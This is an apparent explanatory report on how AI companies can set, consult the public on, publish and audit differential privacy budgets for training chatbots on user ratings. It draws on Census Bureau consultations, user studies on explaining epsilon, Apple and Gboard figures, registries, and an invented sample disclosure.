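Ramesh and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They showed each fact to a small language model between one and 60 times in every pass through the data, and made 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. The model was old and the facts were artificial, so those thresholds won't carry over to a modern chatbot,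 but noise will probably still remove first whatever only a few people contribute. If 30 users correct the same mistake about a regional benefit or a local idiom, the model may learn nothing from their corrections.

The loss also tends to be larger where the model has more to learn. Zhao and colleagues' private model kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary training on two sets of maths problems, but only 45% on a set of common-sense questions, where ordinary training helped far more. Chatbots usually start out weaker in languages with few speakers than in English, so those speakers have the most to gain from feedback. On this evidence, they would also lose the largest share of that gain.

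Sometimes the method excludes small groups. Gao and Yang sort people's comparisons into clusters with similar tastes, so that the synthetic data reflect more than one kind of preference. This improved their results, but they discard any cluster with too few records because the smallest cluster determines the privacy loss of the whole procedure. People with unusual preferences could then have no influence on the model, and the average win rate might barely change.

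Ramesh and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reached a similar conclusion, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov's *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy* (2019).

One result suggests that noise could occasionally help minorities. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, models trained with large privacy budgets, and therefore less noise, exaggerated the most popular opinion, giving it 75% of the probability on average when its proper share was 58%. Models trained with more noise gave it less than 51%. However, random flips spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. A minority gains little if the model assigns less probability to the majority's opinion without learning the minority's.

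The preference experiments don't show how much a speaker of Welsh or Wolof would lose, because their main results are averages over whole test sets, and Gao and Yang worked only in English. A company has to measure this itself. Ponomareva and colleagues describe fairness measures that add up the differences between each group's error rate and the overall rate. This total helps compare methods, but a decision-maker also needs the figure for the group that does worst, because a small total can hide a large loss for one group.

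The test has to be big enough to detect that loss. With 200 test questions in a language, the model's score is uncertain by up to seven points, so a real loss of five could go unnoticed. About 1,500 questions would reduce the uncertainty to 2.5 points. It also helps to ask the private and ordinary models the same questions, and to train each model several times, because one lucky run can hide a loss of a point or two.

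### What to give the decision-maker

A decision-maker should receive a table showing the privacy budget, the unit of data it protects, the overall accuracy loss and the loss for the worst-served group. For a trained model, the table would report these losses using scores on the tasks that matter, such as answering medical questions correctly. It would also state δ, the period covered and where the company adds the noise.

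The table below does this for the survey of answer styles, except that the company asks each user five questions, so the budget per user is five times the budget per vote. The figures in brackets are the percentage points that randomised response adds to the margin. A panel that saw only the first and third columns might settle on ε = 0.5, which adds three points to the margin for the average user. If it saw all four, it would know that this budget allows ε = 2.5 per user and leaves the company almost ignorant of what the smaller group wants. In the last row, each user has a total budget of ε = 1, and the small group's answers are worthless. The panel could then ask the company to pose fewer questions or to add the noise to the totals instead of to each answer.

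| Budget for one vote | Budget for one user | Margin for all 10,000 voters | Margin for 200 speakers of a small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | ±1.0 | ±6.9 |
| ε = 3 | ε = 15 | ±1.1 (+0.1) | ±7.7 (+0.7) |
| ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ±2.1 (+1.1) | ±15 (+8.1) |
| ε = 0.5 | ε = 2.5 | ±4.0 (+3.0) | ±28 (+21) |
| ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ±9.8 (+8.9) | ±70 (+63) |

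## Consulting the people affected

A panel of twenty people can't represent everyone a privacy budget affects, so a company needs to consult more widely before the panel decides. This is difficult because few people can interpret ε, and those with the most to lose may never hear about the consultation. The US Census Bureau made the best-documented attempt.

### What the Census Bureau tried

The Bureau first asked data users for their views in July 2018, through a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It asked which tables they needed, for how small an area, and which laws or funding depended on them. *Equitable differential privacy* (Kaul and Mukherjee, 2024) reports that the only reason given in the notice was a general statement about improving confidentiality, which left many users confused and worried. The Bureau explained its reasons to the public in February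 2019.

The Bureau also published its code. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) counts 62,572 lines of Python in the version used for a 2018 test. Few data users could learn much from that, so the Bureau also released demonstration data based on the 2010 census. A county planner could compare the new figures for her towns with the ones she had used for years. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) counts six sets of demonstration data between 2018 and 2021, though Kaul and Mukherjee date the first to October 2019.

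The Bureau invited comments on each set. At its request, the National Academies held a two-day workshop in December 2019, where researchers reported how the data performed in their work. The Bureau also held several consultations with tribal leaders and produced webinars, handbooks and videos for the public.

This work led the Bureau to change the system. Workshop participants found that the step that removes negative counts was distorting the data, and the Bureau modified that step. In March 2020 the Bureau offered accuracy measures so that users could follow its progress, but users asked for new demonstration data instead, and the Bureau provided it. The Bureau said it chose its final, much larger ε in response to users' feedback. It consulted again on more detailed tables in 2022 and 2023, allowing at least 30 days for comments each time.

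### Why openness did not settle the dispute

Abdu and colleagues studied the public record to find out why the Census Bureau's openness had produced so little trust. Their main criticism is that the Bureau drew attention to ε while equally important decisions were harder to see or influence. Outsiders had no say in whether to use differential privacy and little say in what should count as a breach of confidentiality. The National Congress of American Indians asked the Bureau to exempt state-level counts for tribal areas from the noise, as it had exempted state populations, but the Bureau refused. A larger ε would have made those counts more accurate, but no finite ε could make them exact.

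Technical language was another obstacle. The Bureau needed it to get useful criticism from computer scientists, but it shut out other people. In July 2022 the National Congress wrote that earlier sessions had been "at far too high literacy levels for a lay audience" and were therefore not meaningful consultation. Abdu and colleagues conclude that documents and datasets are not enough unless each community has experts it trusts to explain and use them.

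The Bureau also withheld the file that outside specialists most wanted, the noisy counts before adjustment, which would have let them calculate the error properly. More than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for it in 2021. The Bureau worried that a second set of counts would confuse the public, and it released a first version only in April 2023, after a lawsuit. John Abowd, its former chief scientist, later explained that the stored files mixed noisy counts with confidential information, so the Bureau had to write software to separate them. Kaul and Mukherjee think the Bureau might have avoided the lawsuit by explaining this at the start.

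boyd and Sarathy (2022) argue in *Differential Perspectives* that the change weakened trust in census data and in the Bureau by exposing limitations the data had always had. Critics who had measured the effect of noise on redistricting replied in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022) that misunderstanding can't explain the whole disagreement, because policymakers face a real tradeoff between useful data and privacy. The critics are right. Plainer language and an earlier release of the noisy counts would have prevented some of the quarrels, but a village that needs an exact count would still disagree with a resident who wants privacy.

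Kaul and Mukherjee are more favourable to the Bureau. They judged it by whether it considered its audience, valued what that audience knew, and adapted in response. The 2018 notice did badly on these points and the later workshops did well. They particularly credit the demonstration data, which gave demographers, advocates and computer scientists something in common to discuss. Their evidence comes from published documents, many of them the Bureau's own, so it shows what the Bureau offered better than it shows what people got from it. Abowd himself wrote with a colleague in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) that the Bureau had "benefited enormously" from the engagement but that outsiders were "justifiably disappointed" by its timing, pace and mechanisms.

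### Explaining epsilon

Telling people that differential privacy protects their data doesn't help them judge how strong the protection is. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) warns that calling differential privacy "the gold standard" gives people confidence but no information about what it guarantees. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) surveyed 963 people to test three ways of explaining ε.

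Participants imagined that their employer had asked them to evaluate their manager, who might retaliate against anyone he suspected of complaining. The manager would see only a noisy total, but he would know how everyone else had answered. One group read that, at ε = 0.5, 39 out of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe they had complained if they didn't take part, and 61 out of 100 if they did. At ε = 4, the numbers were 7 and 93. A second group saw the same odds with a picture of 100 small icons. A third saw ten examples of the noisy totals the manager might receive, five if they took part and five if they didn't.

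The researchers asked two true-or-false questions about the risk, such as whether taking part would more than double the manager's chance of suspecting them. People who saw the odds, with or without icons, did better than people who saw sample totals. Those who saw sample totals even felt less well informed than people who read a plain description of the survey with no privacy protection.

None of the explanations made people feel that they understood the protection better, so a company can't rely on asking "Is this clear?" and has to test what people have understood. Participants who learned about ε were much more willing to share their data than those who read a standard description that left ε out, although their willingness fell as the protection weakened. A company that wants more data should therefore be careful not to use a good explanation as advertising.

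People can understand a risk and still reject it. In *To Share or Not to Share*, Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023) asked 311 people, mostly in the UK, whether they would share sensitive text with a non-profit organisation. About half considered giving their medical records to research, and the others 30 days of private messages to a free language-learning app. Each person made 225 choices after reading statements of the form "In 1 out of 100 cases data misuse can occur", which described the risk without showing ε. The risks were calculated from nine values of ε and five dataset sizes.

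The researchers estimated that people were as likely to refuse as to share at an ε of 2.09 for medical records and 0.17 for messages. A lower ε means stronger privacy, so people wanted stricter protection for messages, although earlier research had suggested that they guard medical data more closely. A company therefore shouldn't assume that health conversations are the only ones its users want it to protect strictly.

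It also shouldn't adopt 0.17 as its privacy budget. For messages, the threshold was 3.01 with ten million people in the dataset, but with 10,000 people most participants refused at every ε. The risk formula assumes an attacker must pick one person out of the whole dataset, so the calculated risk falls as the dataset grows. But a husband who already suspects his wife of writing about a divorce doesn't have to search through ten million people. The participants also weren't shown how much the protection would reduce accuracy. A standard questionnaire on privacy attitudes predicted their thresholds only weakly (correlation −0.16), so it is a poor substitute for asking about the risk directly.

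### Helping people who must choose a number

People who set a privacy budget need explanations too. *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018) reports a study of a tool for researchers who hold sensitive data, in which 19 of 20 participants entered suitable privacy settings by following the tool's recommendations. That suggests a well-designed form can prevent mistakes, but also that whoever writes the recommendations may in effect choose the budget.

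Zhu and Castro Fernandez tested whether their indicator of each person's risk helps people choose for themselves. For a simple count, the indicator is the amount the count would change without that person plus the typical size of the noise, which is 1/ε. If the count is of people with an illness, removing a patient changes it by one, and removing a healthy person doesn't change it. At ε = 5, the patient scores 1.2 and the healthy person 0.2, so the patient stands out. At ε = 0.5, they score 3 and 2, because the noise hides most of the difference.

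The researchers recruited 100 people with degrees and a background in computing or mathematics, gave them a short tutorial, and kept the 56 who passed a quiz. Each used a slider to choose an ε between 0.5 and 5 for two questions about a dataset on income. Everyone saw how ε affected accuracy, and 27 of them also saw the range of risk scores. For each question, 19 of those 27 chose 1.5 or 2, while the other 29 people's choices were much more scattered. This difference appeared whether or not people already knew about differential privacy.

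The display may have steered all the participants the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that they chose well. A follow-up test showed how much the display matters. Another 20 people saw histograms of the risk scores instead of ranges, and eight of them chose an ε of 3.5 or more on one question. Zhu and Castro Fernandez suggest that these people saw that most individuals were safe and discounted the few who weren't. A panel should therefore see the risk to the most exposed person separately. The scores reveal private information about the people in the data, so the company should show the panel scores calculated from invented or public records.

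### A procedure for feedback data

The company should start by listing everyone the decision affects, including people who have never used its chatbot.

| Group | What they could lose | How to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers | Privacy, or a better chatbot | Invitations to a random sample, including people who opted out of training |
| Users who never rate | A better chatbot | Invitations to a random sample of accounts, asking why they don't rate |
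| Speakers of small languages | Accuracy, usually before anyone else | Meetings in their own language, run by someone they trust |
| People whom users write about | Secrets they never gave the company | Recruitment from the general public, and groups such as patients' associations or women's shelters |
| Business customers | Confidential plans, or their own clients' data | Contract talks, with separate sessions for employees |

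The company shouldn't contact the people who appear in its users' conversations. It would have to search the conversations for their names, and an invitation would tell them that somebody had written about them. Employees need sessions separate from their employer's because the two may want different things. For example, a manager may be happy to share ratings that contain her staff's complaints about her.

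The company should then show people consequences instead of ε, as Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues also advise in *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects* (2023). Suppose an observer wants to know whether Anna's conversations were in the training data. With δ = 0 and ε = 1 for everything she sent, the company could say: "If Anna doesn't take part, 27 out of 100 possible models would lead the observer to think she did. If she does, 73 out of 100 would." At ε = 4, the numbers are 2 and 98. These are worst-case figures for an observer who makes both kinds of mistake equally often, and the company should say so, because the actual change in an observer's beliefs is often smaller, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out.

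People should see both the privacy risk and the accuracy gained by accepting it, for example how many more medical questions out of 100 the model would answer correctly, with a separate figure for their own language. A regulator needs more detail, including the privacy parameter δ, so *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) offers separate explanations for different audiences.

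Before asking people for their preferences, the company should check that they can explain what the numbers mean. If many can't, it should rewrite the explanation. Zhu and Castro Fernandez could reasonably exclude the 44 people who failed their quiz, because the tool they were testing was meant for specialists. But a company that did the same would exclude many of the people it most needs to hear from.

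All this consultation has to happen before anyone sets the number that fixes the tradeoff, and it should cover more than that number. People can usefully say whether the company should train on their ratings at all, whether it should protect one conversation or everything a user sent, and which mistakes in the model's answers worry them most. If the company has already decided some of these points, it should say so and explain why.

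Finally, the company should record each objection, its response, the reason and the person responsible. If Welsh speakers object that flipping individual votes makes their answers useless, the entry might say that the company now adds noise to the totals instead, and therefore has to store the true votes. The Bureau posts summaries of the feedback it received on each product, which participants in a 2022 workshop had asked for. In the EU, such a record would also help a company show that it had met the GDPR's duty to seek people's views where appropriate.

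### A substitute for demonstration data

The Census Bureau could show people the data for their own town before and after noise was added. A chatbot company can't publish its users' conversations, but it can show users how models trained with different privacy budgets behave. Northwestern IPR advises organisations to simulate several levels of noise before they deploy differential privacy.

The company could take a public collection of chats such as WildChat and pay people to rate the answers if the collection has no ratings. It would then train six versions of the same model, one without noise and five with noise, at ε = 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 per user. Because the conversations are public, it could release all six without using up any of its own users' privacy budget. If it trained them on its users' ratings instead, the privacy loss from the five noisy versions could add up to ε = 15.5, and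 the loss from the version without noise would have no limit.

Participants could ask each model their own questions, in their own language, without knowing which model was which. They should also see measured error rates, because if noise causes five more mistakes in every 100 answers, someone who reads 20 answers will see only about one extra mistake and may not notice it. To demonstrate the privacy risk, the company could add invented secrets to the training data and let outsiders try to extract them.

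Public chats are an imperfect substitute because they lean towards casual use and may include very few speakers of a small language. A public collection may also be much smaller than the company's. Noise reduces accuracy more in small datasets, so the demonstration could exaggerate the loss and lead people to accept a larger ε than the company needs. The company should therefore run the same comparison privately on its real ratings and have an independent board check the results. The panel should then learn how far the two sets of results differ.

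### How consultation goes wrong

A company may consult people after it has made the real decision. When the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, data users got it to change the privacy budget and the method, but they had no chance to choose a different kind of protection. *Escalation of Commitment* overstates the case when it argues that the Bureau had already committed itself to differential privacy when its demonstration data turned out badly, and so could only press on. In a company, the warning signs are a launch date that leaves no time for changes and a list of options that all involve training on ratings. If no changes have been recorded by the end, the consultation probably came too late.

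Organised data users can also dominate a consultation. Most of the people who answered the Bureau worked with census data, and comments on the second set of detailed demonstration data in 2022 were mainly about accuracy, especially for small places and groups. Their complaints were often justified, but the residents whose answers were at risk were not organised in the same way. The Bureau tried to correct for this by reserving time for privacy at its workshops, including a panel of five privacy researchers in 2019. At an AI company, large customers and the company's own product teams are most likely to dominate. If every revision makes ε larger, the company should check who asked for the revisions. It should report comments by group and not count them as votes, since one trade association can easily send more comments than all the people who would be in danger if their secrets were revealed.

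Those people may say nothing. More than 1,000 people attended the Bureau's 2022 workshop in person or online, yet participants concluded that the Bureau had still not identified many users of the data. Someone hiding from a violent partner is even harder to reach, and has good reason not to join a public discussion of what she tells a chatbot. The company should count how many people it has heard from in each group on its list, and treat a zero as a gap in its evidence. It can pay shelters, legal aid offices and patients' associations to speak from experience, and accept anonymous comments without requiring anyone to describe their own case.

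### Consultation and monthly training

An AI company can consult people once a year about the total risk and the rules for staying within it, instead of before every training run. If the panel accepted ε = 2 per user for the year, the engineers could train every month within that total without asking again. This addresses an objection engineers may raise, that consultation is too slow for a company that may retrain its model every month. The Bureau took almost three years from its first notice to the final budget for the redistricting data. Asking more than once a year could also do harm, since participants in the 2022 workshop warned that people grow tired of giving feedback.

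Changes that should reopen the question before the year is over include a weaker unit of privacy, a new use for the ratings, and a larger loss of accuracy for one group than the panel was shown. If researchers discover a new attack, executives can lower ε the same day to strengthen protection. They don't need to consult anyone if the change stays within the agreed rules and wouldn't greatly reduce accuracy for any group.

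The first consultation is the hardest to fit in because it should come before the first training run. A company could allow a month to prepare the demonstration models, 30 days for comments and a month for the panel to decide. In the meantime, it could store new ratings without training on them, or use comparisons from paid annotators. The company would lose about three months of improvement from feedback, but it can't take back what a released model has already revealed.

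Lack of motive is probably a bigger obstacle to consultation than lack of time. Kaul and Mukherjee expect private companies to consult less than government agencies do, because companies answer mainly to investors. They think regulation will have to make companies justify their choices.

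## Publishing, checking and revising the budget

If companies have to justify their privacy budgets, outsiders need to know more than ε to judge those budgets. LinkedIn lets marketers ask statistical questions about the people who engage with their content. It protects each answer at ε = 0.15, which sounds strict, but a marketer can ask many questions, and the cap for one month is ε = 34.9. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a blog post by Damien Desfontaines, reports both figures. The cap also applies to each marketer separately, so two marketers who pooled their answers could learn more than it allows.

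A company that trains on feedback should publish at least the following:

- The unit of privacy. Google once shared data on city travel at ε = 0.66. That figure covered only whether a person made a trip between two particular areas in one week, but the original paper didn't say so explicitly.
- Delta (δ). One of Google's keyboard models has an ε of 4.8 if δ is one in ten billion. By a standard conversion formula, ε would be about 3.6 if δ were one in 100,000, although the model and the noise would be exactly the same.
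- The period the budget covers, how often the company will reuse the data in that time, and what happens when the period ends.
- Anything outside the guarantee. When Facebook released data on shared links, it used the private data in two extra steps and didn't state their privacy cost.
- The accuracy cost, both overall and for the group that loses most.
- Who chose the budget, and for what reason.

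### Apple and Gboard

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect some data from its customers' devices, but it didn't publish the budget. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the budget by examining the software on a Mac (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Apple's software added the noise on the user's computer, so the researchers could decompile the code, watch it run, change its settings and read the reports it prepared for Apple.

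They found that each item had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with academic practice. But the settings allowed several items a day: one emoji at ε = 1, two new words at ε = 2 each, ten links into apps at ε = 1 each, and one search item at ε = 1. The daily total was therefore up to 16. The allowance refilled every day, so simple addition gives a total of up to 480 after 30 days.

Apple later published its own ε values, and some were higher than those in the 2017 software, such as 4 for an emoji instead of 1. Apple states ε for each item, so readers have to calculate the daily total themselves. For new words, ε is 8 and a device can send two a day, so Desfontaines lists the feature at ε = 16 per user per day. His daily figures add up to 54 for someone who takes part in all of Apple's listed uses. He notes that Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the reports, which would probably give a smaller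 ε against outsiders.

Nobody could repeat the 2017 investigation on a chatbot company that adds noise during training. The company would add the noise on its own servers, so users would have no code to decompile. They would depend on what the company published or let an auditor see.

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, is a closer precedent for feedback data, because Google trains language models on what people type and publishes a budget for each language. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) lists an ε of about 1 for Brazilian Portuguese, 4.8 for US English and 6.8 for German, all with a δ of one in ten billion. German speakers can therefore see that their guarantee is weaker than the one for Brazilians and ask Google why. The guarantee applies to each device, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has less protection than the published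 ε would provide on a single device.

### What organisations publish

Khavkin and Toch reviewed 140 sources on differential privacy. Of these, 42 describe systems that companies, governments or non-profits have put into use, and 81 are academic papers included for comparison.

| Source of the figures | Median ε | No reason given for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial systems | 2.7 | 8 of 32 (25%) |
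| Government and non-profit systems | 5.8 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Academic papers | 0.1 | 48 of 81 (59%) |

These medians are a poor guide to what is normal. Some of the figures cover one day and others a whole release, and some systems add noise on the user's device while others add it centrally. The authors had to infer some units of privacy from the text because organisations used no standard terms. Disclosure is probably worse than the table shows, since the survey couldn't list an ε for an undocumented system.

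A company that cited the commercial median to justify its own budget would also be copying some unexplained choices, because a quarter of the commercial systems had budgets with no stated reason. Organisations had themselves cited common practice for six of the 32 systems, and a policy, a regulation or an ethical rule for only four. Khavkin and Toch found no system that took account of the privacy preferences of the people in the data.

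Microsoft has one of the clearer rules. Its machine learning policy caps each user's total privacy loss across all products at ε = 4 over six months. The company may be treating this cap as a target, though. When its researchers developed a method for training a tool that suggests email replies, they tested values from 0.5 to 4 and used 3 as their main example, but the company deployed it at the maximum of 4.

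### The epsilon registry

*Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) proposed a public Epsilon Registry where organisations would have to describe each use of differential privacy. An entry would list the ways one person's data could affect what others see, the unit of privacy, the ε for each item, and how fast a user's total ε grows. It would also state when the organisation stops using the data, which variant of differential privacy it applies, and how it made these choices.

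They wanted research studies to count abandoned analyses too, because the results of a failed attempt influence what a researcher tries next. The same applies to model training. Engineers usually train several versions and keep the best. If they compare the versions on users' ratings, their choice can reveal something about those ratings, so the trial runs belong in the total.

Dwork and her co-authors doubted that companies would volunteer this information, and called for a law to require it. No such law followed, but OpenDP, a Harvard-based project that develops differential privacy tools, announced a voluntary registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025). The registry includes systems from Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office, according to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). Its design draws on *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential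 Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025), a study in which practitioners tried out a prototype.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may take over the registry. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft, describes how it would work. The slides for *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026) gave August 2026 as the approximate launch date for the NIST version.

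The draft sorts entries into three tiers by how much they disclose, not by how strong the protection is, so a company could reach the top tier with ε = 50. Editors would check that an entry is complete and plausible and that each statement has a source, but they wouldn't review code, so every entry would depend on the organisation's own account. The form has useful fields for quantities published without protection and for the reasons behind each choice. It has no separate field for lost accuracy or for the group that loses most, so an AI company would need to add those.

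### A privacy label and a government guide

Most users will never open a registry. Dibia and colleagues also want companies to publish a standard label, modelled on food labels. The top layer would give a summary for the public, and a second layer would give the technical details. Ten of the 12 specialists they interviewed favoured this design. Between them, the specialists named nine kinds of information to disclose, including the unit of privacy, the accuracy, where the noise is added and the results of any attack tests.

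Four specialists suggested replacing or supplementing the numbers with grades such as high, medium and low. Grades would make the label easier to read, but whoever set the boundary between medium and low would be deciding how much risk is acceptable. The specialists' suggestions for ε ranged from 0.001 to 20, though five specialists thought 4 or less was common or ideal. One of their rules for δ is dangerous because it sets δ at one divided by the square root of the number of records. For a million records, δ would be one in 1,000, and a procedure could publish about 1,000 people's records outright and still meet the guarantee.

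The specialists also disagreed about whether the public should see how much accuracy is lost to privacy protection. One feared that organisations would use this figure to talk people out of their privacy. That could happen, but without it nobody can tell what the company gained by accepting a larger ε.

NIST has also published a guide to evaluating such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). It arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top and matters such as data security and collection at the bottom. The upper parts depend on the lower ones, so a small ε can't make up for poor security. The guide also lists common hazards and includes worked examples in code. A regulator or an auditor could use it as a checklist, but no company has to follow it. NIST is part of the Department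 of Commerce, which banned noise at its statistical agencies 15 months after the guide came out, but the ban doesn't cover NIST's guidance.

### Reviewing the accounting and the code

An auditor can start by recalculating ε from the amount of noise, the sampling method and the number of training runs. Desfontaines found a serious error this way in a project that shared smart-meter data from OhmConnect, an energy company. The project's technical paper took an ε of 6.8, multiplied it by the sampling rate of 0.124, and reported 0.843. The correct formula is

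ε = ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) = 4.72.

If an observer's belief starts at 50%, the reported figure would cap it at 70%, while the corrected figure of 4.72 allows it to reach 99%. Even 4.72 may be too low, because the formula assumes simple random sampling and the paper described a different kind. Desfontaines could find and correct the mistake only because the paper had published the inputs to the calculation as well as ε.

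An auditor can review the code to check whether the program does what the calculation assumes. She might find that the program limits the influence of each conversation when the company promised to limit the influence of each user, or that it fails to add noise in some rounds. But she can't tell from the code alone whether the company ran that version, or ran it only 12 times. To check that, she needs the training logs or access during training.

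### Testing with planted records

An auditor can also test the finished model for leaks. Suppose she writes 1,000 fake user histories, each with an unusual secret, and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, she examines the model and guesses whether each of the 65 histories she is surest about was included. If the company's claim of ε = 1 per user is true and δ is negligible, she should be right at most 73% of the time on average, or about 47 of the 65.

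If she is right 60 times, the claim is almost certainly false. At the usual 95% confidence level, her result implies an ε of at least 1.7. If she is right only 33 times, she has learned only that her attack failed, and a better one might still succeed. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines explains that the accounting gives an upper limit on the risk and an attack gives a lower limit. Attacks can therefore disprove a company's ε but can't prove it, however many of them fail.

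The number of planted records also limits what the auditor can show. Even if she guessed all 1,000 correctly, she could conclude only that ε was at least about 5.8. So the test could not disprove a claim of ε = 8, even if the company had added no noise.

The fake records have to match the unit of privacy. To test a guarantee that covers everything a user sent, the auditor needs fake users with many conversations each, because a single planted conversation would test the guarantee too weakly. She should submit their conversations through ordinary accounts so that the company's engineers can't treat them differently. She should also have access to the model's internal scores, because if she can only chat with the model, she will miss leaks that she could detect from the scores.

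### When only a large budget works

Engineers may find that the model is useless at any ε the panel would accept. Desfontaines gives an invented example in which a hospital model needs ε = 42. He would start by improving the accounting, since simple calculations often overestimate the privacy loss of a complicated procedure. In his example, this halves ε to 21 without changing the model.

He would then look at who bears that risk. The ε of 21 covers everything about one patient, but ε is 7 for a single visit and 2 for a single diagnosis. Three-quarters of the patients made only one visit, so their ε is 7, which still lets an observer's suspicion rise from 10% to more than 99%. The patients with the most visits, who are probably the sickest, have the weakest protection.

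After that, he would have experts attack the model, and finally he would make a judgement. He would rather have a large budget than none, because organisations that reject differential privacy usually use weaker methods instead of keeping the data to themselves. Models trained with a large ε have also resisted practical attacks surprisingly well, and the organisation can lower ε if someone finds a new attack.

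His argument holds if the company is going to use the data anyway. For chat feedback, it often has other choices. It could pay annotators to compare answers, train only on conversations from users who have explicitly agreed, or use the ratings only to compute noisy totals. A company should show the panel those alternatives before it asks for ε = 21. If the panel does agree, the company shouldn't advertise the model as differentially private without adding that the guarantee by itself protects individuals very little.

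### A sample disclosure

Plover is an invented chat service with three million users who rate answers. The middle column is the page it publishes.

| Subject | Plover's statement | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| What we protect | All the rated chats from one account, compared with leaving that account out | Someone with two accounts may have ε = 4, and the people she writes about get no guarantee of their own |
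| Budget | ε = 2 and δ = one in a billion for 2027 | None |
| What this means | If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that we trained on your chats, our chatbot can raise that to 7% at most | A suspicion of 10% could rise to 45% |
| Reuse | We train 12 times a year within this budget. We keep ratings for three years, and the budget starts afresh each January | A rating from early 2027 could reach ε = 6 by simple addition |
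| Outside the guarantee | Our staff may read rated chats. We also train our safety filter on them, without noise | The filter may leak what the chatbot doesn't |
| Accuracy cost | The chatbot answers 71 of 100 medical questions correctly, instead of 73. No loss exceeds three points in our 12 largest languages | Nothing on smaller languages, where the loss is probably greatest |
| Who decided | A panel of 20 users set the 7% limit, and our chief executive approved the budget | No non-users took part, and Plover doesn't say who picked the panel |
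| Reason | At ε = 1 we would have lost four more points on medical questions | No margin of error, and no results between 1 and 2 |
| Checks | An outside firm approved our accounting and could not detect planted records | Plover doesn't say how many records the firm planted or whether it saw the training logs |
| Review | Every January, or sooner if necessary | "If necessary" commits Plover to nothing |

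This is far more than the large chatbot companies publish about training on ratings, but the safety filter undermines most of it. The filter is a second model trained on the same chats without a privacy limit, and anyone who can see which messages it blocks can probe it. The combined privacy loss therefore has no limit either. Resetting the budget each January is also a slower version of Apple's daily refill. Plover could fix both problems by promising ε = 2 for as long as it keeps a rating, across every model it trains. It would then have to add more noise or delete ratings sooner, and publish the new accuracy figures.

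### Rivals and misreading

Competitors would learn little from such a page, because ε, δ and the unit of privacy don't reveal how to train a good model. Apple and Google compete directly, and both publish budgets. Other details are more valuable, such as the size of each training batch or the exact scores on internal tests. The company could show those to an independent board and publish only how much the noise changes the scores. Attackers wouldn't gain much either, because the guarantee already assumes that they know the method. A leak that an auditor has found but the company hasn't yet fixed could help them, so the company can reasonably keep it quiet for a short time.

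Dwork and colleagues suggest that another reason for silence is the legal liability a precise public statement creates if it turns out to be wrong. That liability is also a reason for users to want such a statement.

Misreading is a more serious problem. In an example from Desfontaines, one system has ε = 0.2 for each user per day and another has ε = 3 per month. The first looks 15 times as strict, but its budget adds up to 6 over 30 days, twice the other's. One specialist in the label study expected people to compare the numbers anyway and draw wrong conclusions. A company that reported its budget for everything a user sent could look worse than a competitor that protected only the ratings, or than one that used no differential privacy and had no number to report.

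Every company should have to fill in the same form, reporting its privacy budget for the same unit and period and stating plainly what an observer could learn. Companies that don't use differential privacy should have to write "no guaranteed limit" in the space for ε. This would require a law, as Dwork and her co-authors argued, because the first company to fill in the form voluntarily would bear all the criticism.

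### When to reopen the decision

A new attack matters most to a company with a large budget. At ε = 0.5, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so an attack that beats it means the company made a mistake in its code or accounting. At ε = 8, the company is relying on known attacks to fail. If a better attack succeeds, the evidence the panel saw no longer holds, and the company should stop training at that level until the panel meets again.

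A new use of the data should reopen the decision even if ε for the chatbot stays the same. If Plover wants to train an advertising model on its ratings, that model would add to the total privacy loss, and the panel accepted a risk to get better answers, not better advertisements. The company should ask the panel before training starts, while it can still drop the plan.

New groups of users change both sides of the tradeoff. If Plover signs a contract with a chain of clinics, the new conversations will be more sensitive than the ones the panel considered, and the published accuracy figures won't cover clinical questions. The same is true when a service opens to teenagers or launches in another language. The company can leave a new group's ratings out of training until it has measured how the tradeoff changes.

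A change in the law can raise or lower the limit on ε. The EDPB's final guidelines on anonymisation might make ε = 2 too weak for a company to call its model anonymous. A more permissive law would allow a larger ε, but the company would still have to keep the promises it made to users when it collected their ratings.

Better mathematics can also change the published budget. When Desfontaines adopted a tighter conversion formula, several budgets on his list shrank, though nobody's data had become safer. A company whose budget shrinks this way should publish both the old and new figures and explain the difference. If it wants to add less noise because the new figure is lower, it should say so.

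The proposed NIST registry would keep every past version of an entry, and its editors could mark an entry as out of date or take it down until the organisation corrects it. A company should also keep its old disclosures public, because old models stay in use. A smaller budget protects people only in models trained after the change. If an earlier model leaks user data, the company can withdraw it from its own service, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.
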